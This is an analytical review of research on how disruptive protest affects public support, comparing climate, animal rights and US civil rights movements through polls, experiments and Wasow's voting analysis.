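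Sympathisers can thus become more active while the wider public becomes less sympathetic. A group that needs a few thousand committed members might accept that trade-off, especially if the public's reaction is brief. For a group about to fight a referendum, the loss of public sympathy would outweigh the gain in activism.

The following year, the race's organisers introduced several rules to protect the horses, according to *Better for Animals*, Animal Charity Evaluators' review of evidence on advocacy. In YouGov (2024), 83% of people who had watched the race were glad that the organisers were taking steps to prioritise safety. The protest may have added pressure, but the organisers had other reasons to act, since four horses had died at the 2022 meeting and three at the 2023 one. The changes also did not help farmed animals.

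### Other protests and other messages

Social Change Lab also ran an experiment in which 4,757 British participants read short descriptions of protests. In these, activists disrupted a horse race, openly took sheep from a farm, or blockaded a KFC drive-through. The researchers combined the protests with three kinds of message. One appealed to people's love of animals and their wish to do the right thing. Another described how using animals harms both the animals and the environment. The third proposed a plant-based food system as the solution.

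Most combinations of tactic and message worsened participants' attitudes to animals and reduced their support for pro-animal policies and their willingness to act. The KFC blockade did the most harm and the horse race disruption the least. The plant-based solution was one of the less effective messages, according to Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals*. It was also the clearest request for people to change what they eat.

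The researchers had selected people with above-average concern for animals, so these losses occurred among relatively sympathetic participants. This is compatible with the Grand National survey, in which people with very favourable views moved towards the cause. Such people were rare, and most of the participants selected for their concern probably cared more about animals than the average Briton but still ate meat.

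Social Change Lab expects that a representative sample would have reacted even more negatively. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because it excluded people with below-average concern. But in the fracking experiment by Dasch and colleagues, sympathisers reacted more strongly than others against violent tactics. Participants in the animal rights experiment also answered soon after reading, so it provides little evidence about whether the harm lasts.

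### The goal or the target

There are at least two possible explanations for the backlash after the Grand National. Most people may reject Animal Rising's aims, and the protest reminded them of this. Another possibility is that people were angry because the activists interrupted a popular sporting event that has little to do with farming, and a protest with the same aims would have provoked less anger elsewhere.

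Some features of the protest favour the target explanation. Viewers who wanted to watch a race could not do anything about factory farms. The death of the horse Hill Sixteen also gave critics an unusually damaging argument, one they could not have made against a blockade of a fast-food restaurant. The horse's trainer blamed the activists for the death and said the protest was "nothing about horse welfare", according to RNZ's *Trainer blames Grand National activists for horse's death* (2023).

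However, the race was not especially popular. In a YouGov poll of 2,806 adults after the 2023 race, 54% called it cruel to horses, according to *Most Brits believe the Grand National is cruel to horses* by Animal Aid, which wants to ban jump racing. News of the horses' deaths may have raised that figure. In general, Britons object more to using animals for sport than for food. Most accept hunting for food, but 81% want fox hunting to stay illegal, according to Smith's *Britons support trail hunting ban by 50% to 29%* (2025).

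Social Change Lab's experiment also counts against the target explanation. If interrupting a race were the problem, that protest should have done the most harm, but it did the least. The KFC blockade, which had a much closer link to farming, did the most. However, the real race may have provoked a reaction that the experiment missed, because a written description cannot reproduce the anger caused by a live broadcast or a horse's death. The blockade also obstructed ordinary customers, who may have seemed less deserving targets than a racecourse.

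*The vegan dilemma* appears to support the goal explanation more directly. In one of its two experiments, 934 Australian students read news articles about vegan protests or protests against fast fashion. Those who read about vegan protests had worse attitudes to vegans and defended meat-eating more strongly, whether or not the protest was disruptive. Participants also judged the vegan activists less moral and felt less similar to them. In the other experiment, with 449 people in Australia and Britain, disruptive vegan protests worsened attitudes to vegans only among women.

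These results suggest that a vegan message can provoke hostility even when activists stay within the rules, but they do not show that protest harms an unpopular cause more than a popular one. An article about fashion protests is unlikely to change anyone's opinion of vegans, so it serves only as a neutral comparison. A fair comparison of the two causes would also have required measuring whether the fashion protests reduced support for action on fast fashion. The researchers also used real articles, which differed in more than the cause, as Faunalytics' *Do Disruptive Protests Help Vegan Advocacy?* points out.

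On balance, the goal explanation has more evidence behind it, but no study has varied the demand and the target separately. An experiment could do so by giving people a demand either for a ban on cages, which most Britons favour, or for an end to animal farming. Within each group, some participants would read about a protest at a horse race, some about an equally disruptive protest at a chicken farm, and some about the demand alone. The two explanations predict different results:

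| Demand and place of protest | If the goal causes the backlash | If the target causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on cages, chicken farm | Little change | Little change |
| Ban on cages, horse race | Little change | Support falls |
| End to animal farming, chicken farm | Support falls | Little change |
| End to animal farming, horse race | Support falls | Support falls |

Results in the middle two rows would help distinguish between these explanations. If support fell in both rows, that would suggest that both the goal and the target matter. Adding a demand for safer racing would also test whether people dislike any interruption of a race or only one on behalf of farm animals.

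To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between a protest's effects on the two demands, the experiment would need about 780 people in each of the six groups, or roughly 4,700 in total. That is close to the number Social Change Lab recruited. Participants should come from the whole population and state their views on both demands some weeks before the experiment, so that the researchers can compare sympathisers with opponents.

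Few people support an end to animal farming to begin with, so a floor effect could still make the protest appear harmless. The researchers would also need to ask about broader attitudes, such as whether society should treat animals differently. They should repeat the questions months later, because the early answers after the Grand National were a poor guide to the later ones.

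## Civil rights protest and divided white opinion

Most studies of climate and animal rights protest follow public opinion for days or months, and neither movement has yet won its main demands. The American civil rights movement won several of its main demands through the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned racial discrimination in employment and in public places such as hotels and restaurants, and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which protected Black Americans' right to vote. Pollsters asked about both the laws and the protests during those years, so their surveys show what the public thought of a successful movement while it was still protesting.

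### A national majority and a hostile region

In September 1964, two months after President Lyndon Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act, Gallup found that 59% of Americans approved of it and 31% disapproved. Almost nine in ten of those who disapproved thought the law went too far. The following March, Gallup found that a proposed voting rights law was more popular.

| Group | Civil Rights Act: approve / disapprove | Voting rights law: favour / oppose |
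|---|---|---|
| All adults | 59% / 31% | 76% / 16% |
| White Southerners | 24% / 66% | 49% / 37% |
| Whites outside the South | 61% / 28% | not reported |
| Black Americans | 96% approve | not reported |

Most Americans supported the civil rights laws, but the cause was unpopular among white Southerners. Race and region split the country into opposing camps, so the cause was contested despite its national popularity.

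Support also depended on the demand. White Southerners opposed the Civil Rights Act by almost three to one, but more of them favoured the voting law than opposed it. Gallup asked about the voting law between 18 and 23 March 1965, shortly after police had attacked peaceful marchers in Selma, Alabama, and Johnson had called for the law in a speech. White Southerners may have accepted equal voting rights all along, or the events of that month may have persuaded some of them.

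Public support also changed quickly. Schwartz (1967), in *Trends in White Attitudes Toward Negroes*, reports polls on a law that would give everyone the right to be served in hotels, restaurants and theatres. Support rose from 49% in June 1963 to 61% in January 1964, when 71% of Northerners and 20% of Southerners were in favour. The demand thus lacked majority support during the demonstrations of spring 1963. The March on Washington and President Kennedy's assassination both took place between the two polls, which cannot separate their effects.

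Many supporters wanted the government to go slowly. *Mixed views about civil rights but support for Selma demonstrators* (Kohut, 2015) cites a poll in which 68% wanted moderation in enforcing the Civil Rights Act and only 19% wanted vigorous enforcement. Between March and May 1965, the share who thought the Johnson administration was moving too fast on integration rose from 34% to 45%. According to Schwartz, most of that increase seems to have occurred in the North, where civil rights groups were holding large demonstrations for the first time. Northern whites had approved of ending segregation in the South, but some evidently had doubts once the protests reached their own region.

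### Disapproval of the protests

Most Americans disliked the protests, including peaceful ones. The table shows answers from national polls in the Roper Center's *iPOLL Search Results*. The Freedom Riders rode buses through the South to challenge segregation. In sit-ins, Black protesters occupied places, such as lunch counters, that refused to serve them.

| Date | Question | Favourable to the protesters | Unfavourable |
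|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 1961 | Approve of the Freedom Riders? (people who could say who they were) | 22% | 61% |
| May–June 1961 | Do sit-ins and other demonstrations help or hurt integration in the South? | 28% | 57% |
| June 1963 | Do mass demonstrations help or hurt racial equality? | 27% | 60% |
| August 1963 | View of the planned March on Washington (people who had heard of it) | 23% | 60% |
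| May 1964 | Do mass demonstrations help or hurt racial equality? | 16% | 74% |
| October 1964 | Should demonstrations continue or stop? | 19% | 73% |
| May 1965 | Side with civil rights groups or Alabama over Selma? | 48% | 21% |
| July 1965 | Have demonstrations helped or hurt Black rights? | 36% | 45% |

People's answers to the questions about whether protest helps or hurts were a poor guide to what was happening. Between June 1963 and May 1964, the share who thought mass demonstrations hurt the cause rose by 14 points, while support for a law against segregated hotels and restaurants rose by 12 points over roughly the same period. Gallup points out that Americans became more convinced that demonstrations were harmful after the March on Washington, which Americans now remember as a high point of the movement. This is a reason to distrust modern polls in which the British or German public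 says climate blockades set the cause back.

Many people who supported civil rights also disapproved of the demonstrations. In September 1964, 59% of the public approved of the Civil Rights Act, and a month later 73% wanted the demonstrations to stop. Even if that 73% included all of the 41% who did not approve of the law, the other 32% must have approved of it, which is more than half of the law's supporters. The figure is approximate because the two polls used different samples, and the October question may have encouraged people to say the demonstrations should stop by mentioning that the protesters had "made their point".

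Some of this hostility had little to do with rule-breaking. The March on Washington was a legal rally, yet six in ten of those who had heard of the plan viewed it unfavourably. Schwartz reports a 1965 Harris survey in which 68% called civil rights demonstrators more harmful than helpful to American life, slightly more than the 65% who said the same of women who gossip all the time. Schwartz suspects the question drew unusually critical answers about everyone. Still, in a December 1963 national survey, fewer than half of even college-educated white Northerners, the group most favourable to integration, approved of the movement's actions.

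Respect for the law could also work in the movement's favour. In the summer of 1964, Northern students went to Mississippi to help Black residents register to vote. A Harris Poll (1964) found that Americans disapproved of this by two to one. But 78% favoured sending federal troops if Mississippi resisted court orders to desegregate its schools, as did 54% of white Southerners.

Both reactions appeared in polls about Selma. Whites sided with the civil rights groups over Alabama by 46% to 21%, according to Kohut, though most white Southerners had opposed the Civil Rights Act the year before. Respondents had to choose between the marchers and the state whose police had beaten them, so siding with the marchers did not necessarily mean approving of marches. In a Gallup poll from the same month as the marches, 56% of Americans said they would disapprove of clergy from their own church joining civil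 rights protests.

Andrews, Beyerlein and Tucker Farnum (2016), in *The legitimacy of protest*, combined a 1961 survey of nearly 700 white adults in the South with records of local protest and politics. They conclude that protest also gained sympathy from a small minority of whites living near it. However, sit-ins were most likely in cities with many Black college students, and such cities may have had more liberal white residents to begin with. Whites were generally more favourable to protest outside the Deep South, in counties where white moderates were active, and where segregationist politics was weaker. This fits the idea that protest does better in places that are already friendlier to it.

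The students who sat in at lunch counters seem to have misjudged white opinion. They tended to believe that most whites did not want strict segregation, and this mistaken belief made them more hopeful of success. Some might not have taken part if they had seen an accurate poll.

### Donations to moderate groups

Haines studied funding instead of opinion and reached a more favourable view of Black radicals. Outside funding for moderate civil rights organisations grew as radical groups became more prominent, and Haines took this as evidence of a positive radical flank effect. According to Morgan, the money came from individuals, churches, labour unions, foundations, corporations, the government, and social and fraternal organisations.

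As a measure of support, income has an advantage over opinion polls because donating costs money and answering a poll is free. But donors are a small and unusual part of the public. If, to take an invented example, 2% of people gave to moderate groups and all of them doubled their gifts after a riot, the groups' income would double even if everyone else turned against them.

Large donors may also have had reasons that ordinary people did not share. A company with shops in a city that had seen riots might have funded a moderate group to have someone to negotiate with or to prevent another riot. Such a donation would help the moderates without showing that anyone had become more sympathetic to racial equality. Donors can also influence a group's aims. The NAACP, a moderate civil rights organisation, shifted its campaigning from racial violence to segregated schools after 1930, possibly because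 of its biggest funder, the Garland Fund.

Moderate organisations could raise more money from sympathetic donors while losing favour with the white public, so the growth in funding is consistent with the polls from the later 1960s. In October 1966, 85% of whites told Harris that demonstrations hurt Black rights more than they helped, and that December half of whites thought Martin Luther King was hurting the cause. In a 1969 survey, by contrast, 70% of Black Americans said that sit-ins, boycotts and similar protests had helped, and 14% said they had hurt.

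The rise in income also does not prove that radicals caused it. Moderate groups had just won two historic laws, which might have attracted donors anyway, and the government was spending more on poor neighbourhoods. Isolating the radicals' effect would require knowing how much the moderates would have received without them.

### From protests to headlines

White voters overwhelmingly backed Johnson in 1964, but by 1968 enough of them had left the Democrats to help elect the Republican Richard Nixon. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examines whether Black-led protests contributed to both results. Wasow argues that protesters' tactics influence how newspapers cover them, that the coverage influences what the public worries about, and that those worries influence how people vote.

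Wasow collected 3,213 newspaper articles about 500 randomly chosen Black-led protests. Articles about nonviolent protests used the word "march" about two and a half times as often as articles about violent ones, and mentioned civil rights more often. Articles about violent protests used "shot" about three times as often and mentioned police and looting more. Coverage concentrated on rights when protesters were peaceful, even if police attacked them, and on disorder when protesters were violent, even if police held back.

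Protests in which activists were violent received more and longer articles in the *New York Times*, placed closer to the front page. But they also made disorder more salient, which helped politicians who promised to restore order.

Wasow then compared protests with speeches in Congress, 274,950 front-page headlines, and polls on the country's most important problem. The share of Americans who named civil rights jumped from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, as protests spread, and then fell almost as fast. Concern about crime and disorder peaked at around 41% in August 1967, during a wave of riots.

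Wasow used Granger causality tests to examine the order of events. These tests check whether adding the past values of one series improves predictions of another based on its own past. Nonviolent protest predicted later headlines, speeches in Congress and public concern about civil rights. Violent protest predicted headlines and speeches about riots, but not public concern about disorder. Wasow suggests that riots and concern may have risen too closely together for monthly polls to show which came first.

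Protests could precede a change in opinion without causing it, since one event might set off protests quickly and influence opinion more slowly. To check for coincidence, Wasow also tested whether nonviolent protest predicted talk of riots and whether violent protest predicted talk of civil rights. Only one of these 18 tests was statistically significant, about what chance alone would produce.

### From headlines to votes

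Wasow measured the effect on voting using the Democratic share of each county's presidential vote in 1964, 1968 and 1972. A county counted as exposed if there had been a protest of some size within 100 miles in the two years before the election. Comparing each county with itself over time removed the influence of fixed characteristics such as location. To reduce the risk of wrongly inferring how white residents voted from county totals (the ecological fallacy), Wasow also ran the analysis on only counties that were at least 90% white.

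Something that affected votes could still have affected the timing of protests too, so Wasow used rainfall as a natural experiment. After King's assassination on 4 April 1968, violent protests broke out in 137 places, about 95% of them within a week. People are less likely to gather in the rain, so some areas saw less unrest because it was wet. Rain in April should not affect how people vote in November except by preventing unrest.

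The method divides the difference in votes between wet and dry counties by the difference in unrest. As an invented example, suppose rain reduced the share of counties near a riot by 20 percentage points, and the Democrats did 1.2 points better in wet counties. The estimated effect of a nearby riot would be 1.2 divided by 0.2, or a loss of 6 points for the Democrats.

| Protest within 100 miles | Method | Change in the Democratic share |
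|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | Same counties over three elections | about +1.6 points |
| Violent | Same counties over three elections | −2.2 to −5.4 points |
| Violent, April 1968 | Comparison of similar counties | −1.6 to −1.8 points |
| Violent, April 1968 | Rainfall | −5.6 to −7.9 points |

As a check, Wasow repeated the rainfall analysis for the days before the assassination and for 11 to 30 April, when there was little unrest. Rain on those days was not significantly related to the November vote, as one would expect if rain affected the vote only by reducing unrest.

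The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the rainfall estimates are three to five times as large as those from the simpler comparison for the same month. Rain also falls over whole regions at once, so if it rained that week mostly in places where the Democrats were keeping their support for other reasons, the method would overstate how much the riots contributed to their losses elsewhere. The checks on other days make this less likely but cannot rule it out.

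Wasow also simulated the 1968 election without the April unrest, assuming the unrest had cost the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, about two points in exposed counties. Humphrey won about 75% of the simulated elections. That figure also assumes that all the lost votes had gone to Nixon and none to George Wallace, the segregationist third-party candidate.

The estimate for nonviolent protest is less secure than the one for violence because no natural experiment supports it. Wasow's records of nonviolent protest come from the *New York Times*, which missed many events. According to *Did local civil rights protest liberalize whites' racial attitudes?* (Biggs, Barrie and Andrews, 2020), the newspaper reported no civil rights protest in 20 of 64 Southern counties that had sit-ins in spring 1960. The paper re-examines a study by Mazumder, who used the same kind of records to argue that whites in counties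 with protests in the early 1960s still held more liberal racial views about 45 years later.

Biggs and colleagues found that Mazumder had left out college education, which is associated with both protest and liberal views. When they added it, along with several other county characteristics, the estimated effect on whites' support for affirmative action fell from 2 points to about 1 and was no longer significant. Eight of the nine combinations of protest measures and outcomes showed no significant effect. Wasow's analysis accounts for high school education but not college education. Comparing each county with itself removes fixed differences between college towns and other places. But if college towns were already becoming more Democratic, that trend may explain some of the 1.6 points.

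### What the votes measure

Wasow's results suggest that reactions to protest depend on more than public support for its goal. Nonviolent and violent protests served broadly the same cause in the same country within a few years of each other, yet they seem to have moved white voters in opposite directions. Although a majority supported the Civil Rights Act, the Democrats, the party most closely associated with it, still lost votes after riots.

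But voting Democratic is only a rough measure of support for racial equality. Someone could approve of the Civil Rights Act, fear riots and vote for Nixon without changing their opinion about segregation. The result shows that the movement's allies lost votes, but not necessarily that the tactics backfired by reducing support for racial equality.

By the late 1960s the movement's demands had also expanded from equal treatment under the law in the South to include better jobs and housing in Northern cities. Schwartz describes several communities where whites disapproved more of picketing segregated schools than of the March on Washington, and attributes the difference to the effect that school pickets could have on whites' own lives. Some of the votes that the Democrats lost in places with riots may therefore reflect opposition to the new demands.

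Wasow's category of violence is also broad. The main records of violent protest include events that caused either injuries or property damage, so they cannot show whether burning an empty building lost as many votes as attacking people.

Wasow did not measure individual voters' prior sympathy. In the simulations, Humphrey most often gained Delaware, Illinois, Missouri, New Jersey and Ohio. Wasow attributes Humphrey's loss of these states to white moderates who switched to the law-and-order candidate. Committed segregationists in the Deep South were unlikely to vote for Humphrey anyway. If Wasow is right, the people who reacted were those with weaker commitments, as in Barcelona after the Gràcia riots.

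### The protests of 2020

In 2020, Black Lives Matter protests against police violence spread across the United States after a police officer killed George Floyd. Most were peaceful, but some involved looting or arson. Shuman and colleagues found that conservatives living near this mix of protests were more supportive of the movement's policy goals, but only in relatively liberal counties.

This finding seems to contradict Wasow's, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect. Conservatives who live in liberal counties may differ from other conservatives in ways that make them more open to police reform, and whether they lived near a riot didn't depend on something as random as the weather. The protests also mixed peaceful and violent tactics, so the peaceful marches may have persuaded people despite nearby violence, or the violence may have made the marchers' demands seem more urgent.

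Mclaren and Walker (2024), in *By Any Means Necessary*, avoided the problem of where people live by running a survey experiment with Black and white Americans. All participants learned that police had killed an unarmed Black man. Some heard of no protest, while others heard of protests ranging from a simple march to one in which people set fire to an empty police headquarters.

Both Black and white participants judged the protesters more harshly as the protest became more disruptive, and whites tended to react more strongly. This roughly fits the idea that sympathy with a movement softens reactions to its tactics, since Black Americans generally support the movement more. The fracking experiment found the opposite, with sympathisers reacting more strongly to violence than others did. But race is not the same as prior sympathy, and Black participants may also have thought about their own experience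 of the police or what a riot would do to their neighbourhood.

White participants who heard about a protest were also more confident that Black Lives Matter could bring about racial equality, even when the protest was disruptive. Black participants' views of the movement's effectiveness did not change. A person can think a movement is powerful without wanting it to succeed, so this result is not evidence that white participants supported its goals more. It does show that people who dislike a protest don't always conclude, as most Americans did in the early 1960s, that it fails.

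Other research reviewed by Mclaren and Walker found mixed effects. In one experiment, news reports that emphasised rioting reduced both support for the movement and criticism of the police. In Los Angeles, by contrast, voters who lived near the 1992 riots, which followed the police beating of Rodney King, developed more liberal policy preferences. Enos, Kaufman and Sands, who studied those riots, attribute the change to mobilisation, particularly among Black voters. The riots may therefore have helped the cause by bringing sympathisers to the polls rather than by persuading opponents.

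### Reconciling 1968 and 2020

Wasow measured how whites in mostly white counties voted, while the Los Angeles study included many Black voters. A riot could drive moderate whites away from a party and bring Black voters to it, and its overall effect would depend on how many of each lived nearby. Wasow's counties had few Black voters to mobilise, so his estimates leave out most of the party's possible gain among them.

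The studies of 2020 also measured different outcomes. Shuman and colleagues asked about policies, while Mclaren and Walker asked about the protesters and the movement's effectiveness. White moderates in 1968 might have given similar answers if asked about policy. Schwartz reports that after the 1965 Watts riots in Los Angeles, 72% of white Californians agreed that the riots had drawn attention to bad conditions in Black slums, and 70% that people had become less sympathetic to the civil rights movement. The second figure again measures beliefs about others, but together the answers suggest that people could take the grievance seriously while expecting the riots to damage the movement.

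The public had changed by 2020. Enos told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the riots of the 1960s came when racial tension was near its peak and caused far more destruction than recent unrest. A white voter in 1968 might have seen burning city blocks on the news several summers in a row, while someone who lived near protests in 2020 was more likely to see a large peaceful crowd and a few damaged shops.

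Neither period's evidence supports the view that radical tactics are safe when a national majority sympathizes with a movement's goal. The 1960s evidence is stronger on how violence affects elections because it includes the natural experiment with rainfall. The 2020 evidence is more relevant to support for particular policies, but most of it shows only a correlation between support and nearby protest. The exception is the survey experiment, which found that arson caused both Black and white Americans to think worse of the protesters.

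### Winning against a local majority

The civil rights movement won in the South even though two-thirds of white Southerners disapproved of the Civil Rights Act. Congress could impose the Act on the region because most whites elsewhere supported it. Before then, only the North had laws against discrimination in jobs and public places, according to Filvaroff and Wolfinger, who worked in Washington while Congress debated the Act. They recall that the final law was stronger than informed observers had expected.

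Organisers aimed their protests at this national audience. They chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers, and Selma was also close to television stations in Montgomery. A protest that angered most local whites could still succeed if it showed the rest of the country how those whites treated peaceful marchers.

Some protests put direct pressure on local whites. A sit-in cost a shop money while it lasted, and the owner could decide to serve Black customers without waiting for most white residents to agree. Some Southern cities desegregated their lunch counters after sit-ins, while others continued to refuse.

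Protesters facing local opposition can appeal to the public elsewhere, but this works only if that public is more sympathetic and the government will act on its behalf. The strategy would not have helped a movement whose goal most of the country rejected. It also became harder to use when the protests moved north, because Northern whites were then both the national audience and the people the protesters were asking to change.

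The "local majority" was partly a product of the system the protesters were trying to end. Southern officials kept many Black citizens from voting, so politicians there could ignore people who overwhelmingly supported civil rights. The Voting Rights Act let those citizens vote in later elections, which in some places could change which side had the majority even if no white voters changed their minds.

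## Comparing the three causes

The common view is that the same disruption, such as blocking a road, helps a popular cause more than a contested one. Studies of how sympathisers and opponents react to one movement cannot test this, because the cause stays the same. More direct evidence comes from a survey of academics, an experiment in the Netherlands and comparisons between movements.

### What protest researchers expect

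In 2023, Social Change Lab and Apollo Academic Surveys asked 120 specialists in sociology, political science and related fields how effective disruptive protest would be for four kinds of issue, which differed in public awareness and support. Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) reports that 69% thought disruption would be effective when awareness and support were both high, but only 30% thought so when awareness was high and support was low. Social Change Lab reports that for farmed animals, the survey's example of an issue with low awareness and low support, 48% thought disruption would be effective and 42% thought it would be ineffective.

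The table also shows the answers of the 22 academics who added comments.

| Awareness / support | Example | All experts: effective | Commenters: effective / ineffective / no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | Climate change | 69% | 16 / 3 / 3 |
| High / low | Anti-vaccination | 30% | 10 / 9 / 3 |
| Low / high | Traffic safety | published only as a chart | 11 / 8 / 3 |
| Low / low | Farmed animals | 48% | 12 / 7 / 3 |

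Of the 22 commenters, eleven thought disruption would work better for climate change than for anti-vaccination, ten rated the two equally and one thought it would work worse. There was no such tendency for the less familiar issues, as seven rated disruption higher for traffic safety than for farmed animals, seven rated it lower and eight rated the two equally. These academics seem to think public support matters mainly once people know about an issue. But they rated disruption higher for anti-vaccination than the full sample did, so their views may not be typical.

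Colin Davis of the University of Bristol told Apollo Academic Surveys that disruption can help a well-known, popular cause by turning public conversation towards it. Davis saw nothing to gain from making people discuss a cause that most of them already know about and reject. Colin Beck of Pomona College, by contrast, thought disruption might backfire when the public is already sympathetic but could attract useful attention when people are unaware of the issue.

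The gap between 69% and 30% may also reflect what the experts thought of the examples. The questionnaire defined "effective" as bringing about "overall positive outcomes". An academic who believes that vaccines save lives might hesitate to call any result of an anti-vaccination protest positive, even if it served the protesters well. The traffic safety example caused a different problem, because Pamela Oliver of the University of Wisconsin, Madison, had trouble imagining an issue with high public support but low awareness.

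### How much weight the survey can bear

Social Change Lab started with a list of about 100 academics whose papers it had read and thought were good, or who edited leading journals. Just over half replied. The organisation also asked them to forward the survey to two or three suitable colleagues, so more than half of the 120 participants probably came through referrals. People may recommend colleagues who share their approach, and the original list depended on Social Change Lab's own view of good research. *Do protests work*, a critical review of the organisation's earlier literature review, found that the earlier review's core claims were well supported but that it overstated the strength of some evidence.

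Only 40 people answered a further set of questions about animal protest, which Social Change Lab made optional because it thought the subject was outside many participants' expertise. The 48% to 42% split comes from the main survey, not from these optional questions.

The 40 were much more likely to say that disruptive animal protests backfire than the full sample was to say the same of disruptive climate protests (45%). The questionnaire had prompted this difference, so it is weaker support for the common view than it seems. According to Apollo Academic Surveys' *Expert survey on social movements and protest* (2023), the introduction to the animal questions described the issue as having much lower salience and less support than climate change, and noted that 37.1% of Swiss voters had backed a ban on factory farming. Participants were then asked to use this context in their answers, which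 gave anyone who already held the common view a reason to predict more backfire.

Some experts also said that disruptive climate protest was both effective and prone to backfire. If all 120 answered both questions, at least 14% must have said both. Social Change Lab suggests that they had different tactics in mind. When another question specified nonviolent climate protests aimed at the government, 90% thought these were at least somewhat effective.

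Even a perfect sample of experts could supply only forecasts, which do not show whether a blockade for a popular cause led to a new law or whether one for an unpopular cause prevented it. In 1964, most Americans thought mass demonstrations were hurting racial equality, even as support for civil rights laws was rising. Specialists should judge better than the public did, but they rely on much the same research as everyone else. Omar Wasow, Brent Simpson, Ben Kenward and Oscar Berglund all took part in the survey, so treating it as independent confirmation of their studies would count some of the evidence twice.

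Several participants doubted that they could give useful answers. One declined to answer the questions about backfire because experts "don't know", at least not in a way that applies generally. Kenward advised organisers to listen more closely to experienced organisers with a proven record than to social scientists.

### The same roadblock by farmers and climate activists

*Public Support for Pro-environment and Environment-Critical Movements* (De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem, 2025) reports an experiment that attributed the same actions to different protesters. In June 2023, 2,528 Dutch people each read two short descriptions of protests against the cabinet's climate or environmental plans. The descriptions randomly varied whether the protesters were farmers or climate activists, whether they gathered on the Malieveld (a field in The Hague used for legal protests), obstructed a highway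 or vandalised state property, and whether some of them assaulted police officers.

Participants rated their support for the protesters' actions from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. Ratings averaged 0.12 higher for farmers than for climate activists. Participants supported disruptive protests in 31% of the cases involving farmers and about 15% of those involving activists.

But disruption reduced support for both groups by about the same amount. Compared with a legal protest, blocking a highway lowered support by an average of 0.07 and vandalism by 0.15, and neither drop differed significantly between farmers and activists. The farmers' advantage therefore shows that people liked them more whatever they did, not that roadblocks work better for them.

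The experiment could still have missed a modest difference. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.3, which is plausible on this scale, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of roughly 0.06 between the two groups' losses from a roadblock. That gap is almost as large as the average loss, so farmers may still lose somewhat less than the other group when they block a road.

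It is also unclear which group had the more popular cause. The descriptions mentioned only that the protesters were dissatisfied with the cabinet's plans, so readers had to infer what the protesters wanted instead. Dutch farmers had been protesting against environmental measures, although 83% of people in the Netherlands agree that EU environmental law is necessary to protect nature and the environment in their country. Yet even city dwellers felt warmer towards farmers than towards climate activists, so a group can evidently be popular while opposing policies that serve a popular goal.

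Political views made a large difference to the ratings. Right-leaning participants gave farmers who blocked highways an average rating of 0.56, which is slightly supportive, and were much harsher on climate activists who did the same. Left-leaning participants rated the groups more equally, slightly favoring the activists. The researchers asked only about the protesters' actions, so the results don't measure whether anyone changed their mind about environmental policy.

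Newspaper coverage may have contributed to the difference. De Kleer and colleagues rated the tone of 880 articles from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). *De Telegraaf*, a tabloid with a more right-leaning readership, averaged −0.45 on climate activists and −0.06 on farmers. The broadsheet *NRC* averaged 0.09 on activists and −0.23 on farmers. The researchers could not establish whether the coverage shaped readers' opinions or followed them. Either way, comparing two causes also means comparing their press coverage.

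The Week's *Just Stop Oil* describes other experiments, which measured support for protesters' demands on climate change, racial justice and abortion rights among British, American and Polish participants. Changes that made participants less supportive of the protesters had no effect on support for their demands. If only popular goals were safe from backlash, support for the demands should have fallen on an issue as divisive as abortion. But opinions on abortion may be too firm to shift, so the result does not show that an unfamiliar and unpopular demand would be equally safe.

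### Three causes side by side

The climate, animal rights and civil rights movements provide evidence from real protests. The table compares some of the main results.

| Protest | Public support | Tactic | Target | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate: M25, 2022 | About 80% call climate change important; fewer back an end to new oil and gas licences | Motorway blockade | Drivers | Support for Friends of the Earth and for climate policies | Slightly more support for the group among people who learned more; no clear effect on policies |
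| Animal rights: Grand National, 2023 | 87% call farm animal welfare important; far fewer would end animal farming | Delaying a race | Racegoers and viewers | Attitudes to animals | Worse at first among people who heard more; no clear difference after six months |
| Civil rights: nonviolent protest, 1960s | 59% approved of the Civil Rights Act in 1964 | Marches, sit-ins and similar protests | Segregated businesses, officials and governments | Democratic share of the vote | About 1.6 points higher |
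| Civil rights: riots, April 1968 | No directly comparable poll; demands had widened since 1964 | Violence and property damage | No single target | Democratic share of the vote | 1.6 to 7.9 points lower |

The first two rows seem to fit the common view, since the climate protest did little visible harm and the animal rights protest caused a temporary backlash. But the climate protest's target was also more closely related to its cause, because motorway traffic burns fossil fuels, whereas the Grand National, a horse race, has little to do with farming. *Do disruptive protests work*, a webinar on recent research, covers an analysis of protests by Animal Rising and Just Stop Oil, along with two British experiments. Disruptive protests with a weak connection to their cause reduced support for the group, though they often attracted more media coverage and donations. The animal rights protest might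 therefore have caused a backlash even if its cause had been as popular as climate action.

The causes also differed in salience. Many people already rank climate change among their country's main problems, while animal farming is not among the top 20 issues for the British public. A protest about a neglected issue has more attention to gain, but its audience may also have less settled opinions.

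The movements also differ in structure. Social Change Lab thinks it plausible that a radical flank helps moderates most in a large movement, such as the climate movement, where people can easily tell the factions apart. The M25 survey asked about a well-known moderate group, while the main results from the Grand National survey concern attitudes to animals, so their results could have differed even if the public had reacted to both protests in the same way.

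Even how the causes rank in public support depends on the question, since farm animal welfare is at least as popular as climate action when people are asked about broad principles. A researcher who chose the questions after seeing the results could make either cause look more popular.

The two kinds of civil rights protest had opposite results, which suggests that tactics can matter even within one cause. Those results are for votes, so it would be fairer to compare them with other votes than with attitudes to animals. For climate, *Do disruptive protests work* reports the closest evidence, an analysis of polls from Britain, Sweden and Germany which found that disruptive protests can shift voting intentions towards pro-climate parties. Nonviolent disruption therefore looks helpful in both movements. There is no matching result for animal rights, which would provide the most useful contrast.

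Three causes are too few to separate the effects of public support, tactic, target and salience. Even the simplest equation relating these influences to the result for each cause would contain five unknown numbers, one for each influence and one for the starting level. Three results cannot determine five unknowns, so many different explanations would fit the data perfectly, and public support could account for anywhere from all to none of the differences between the causes.

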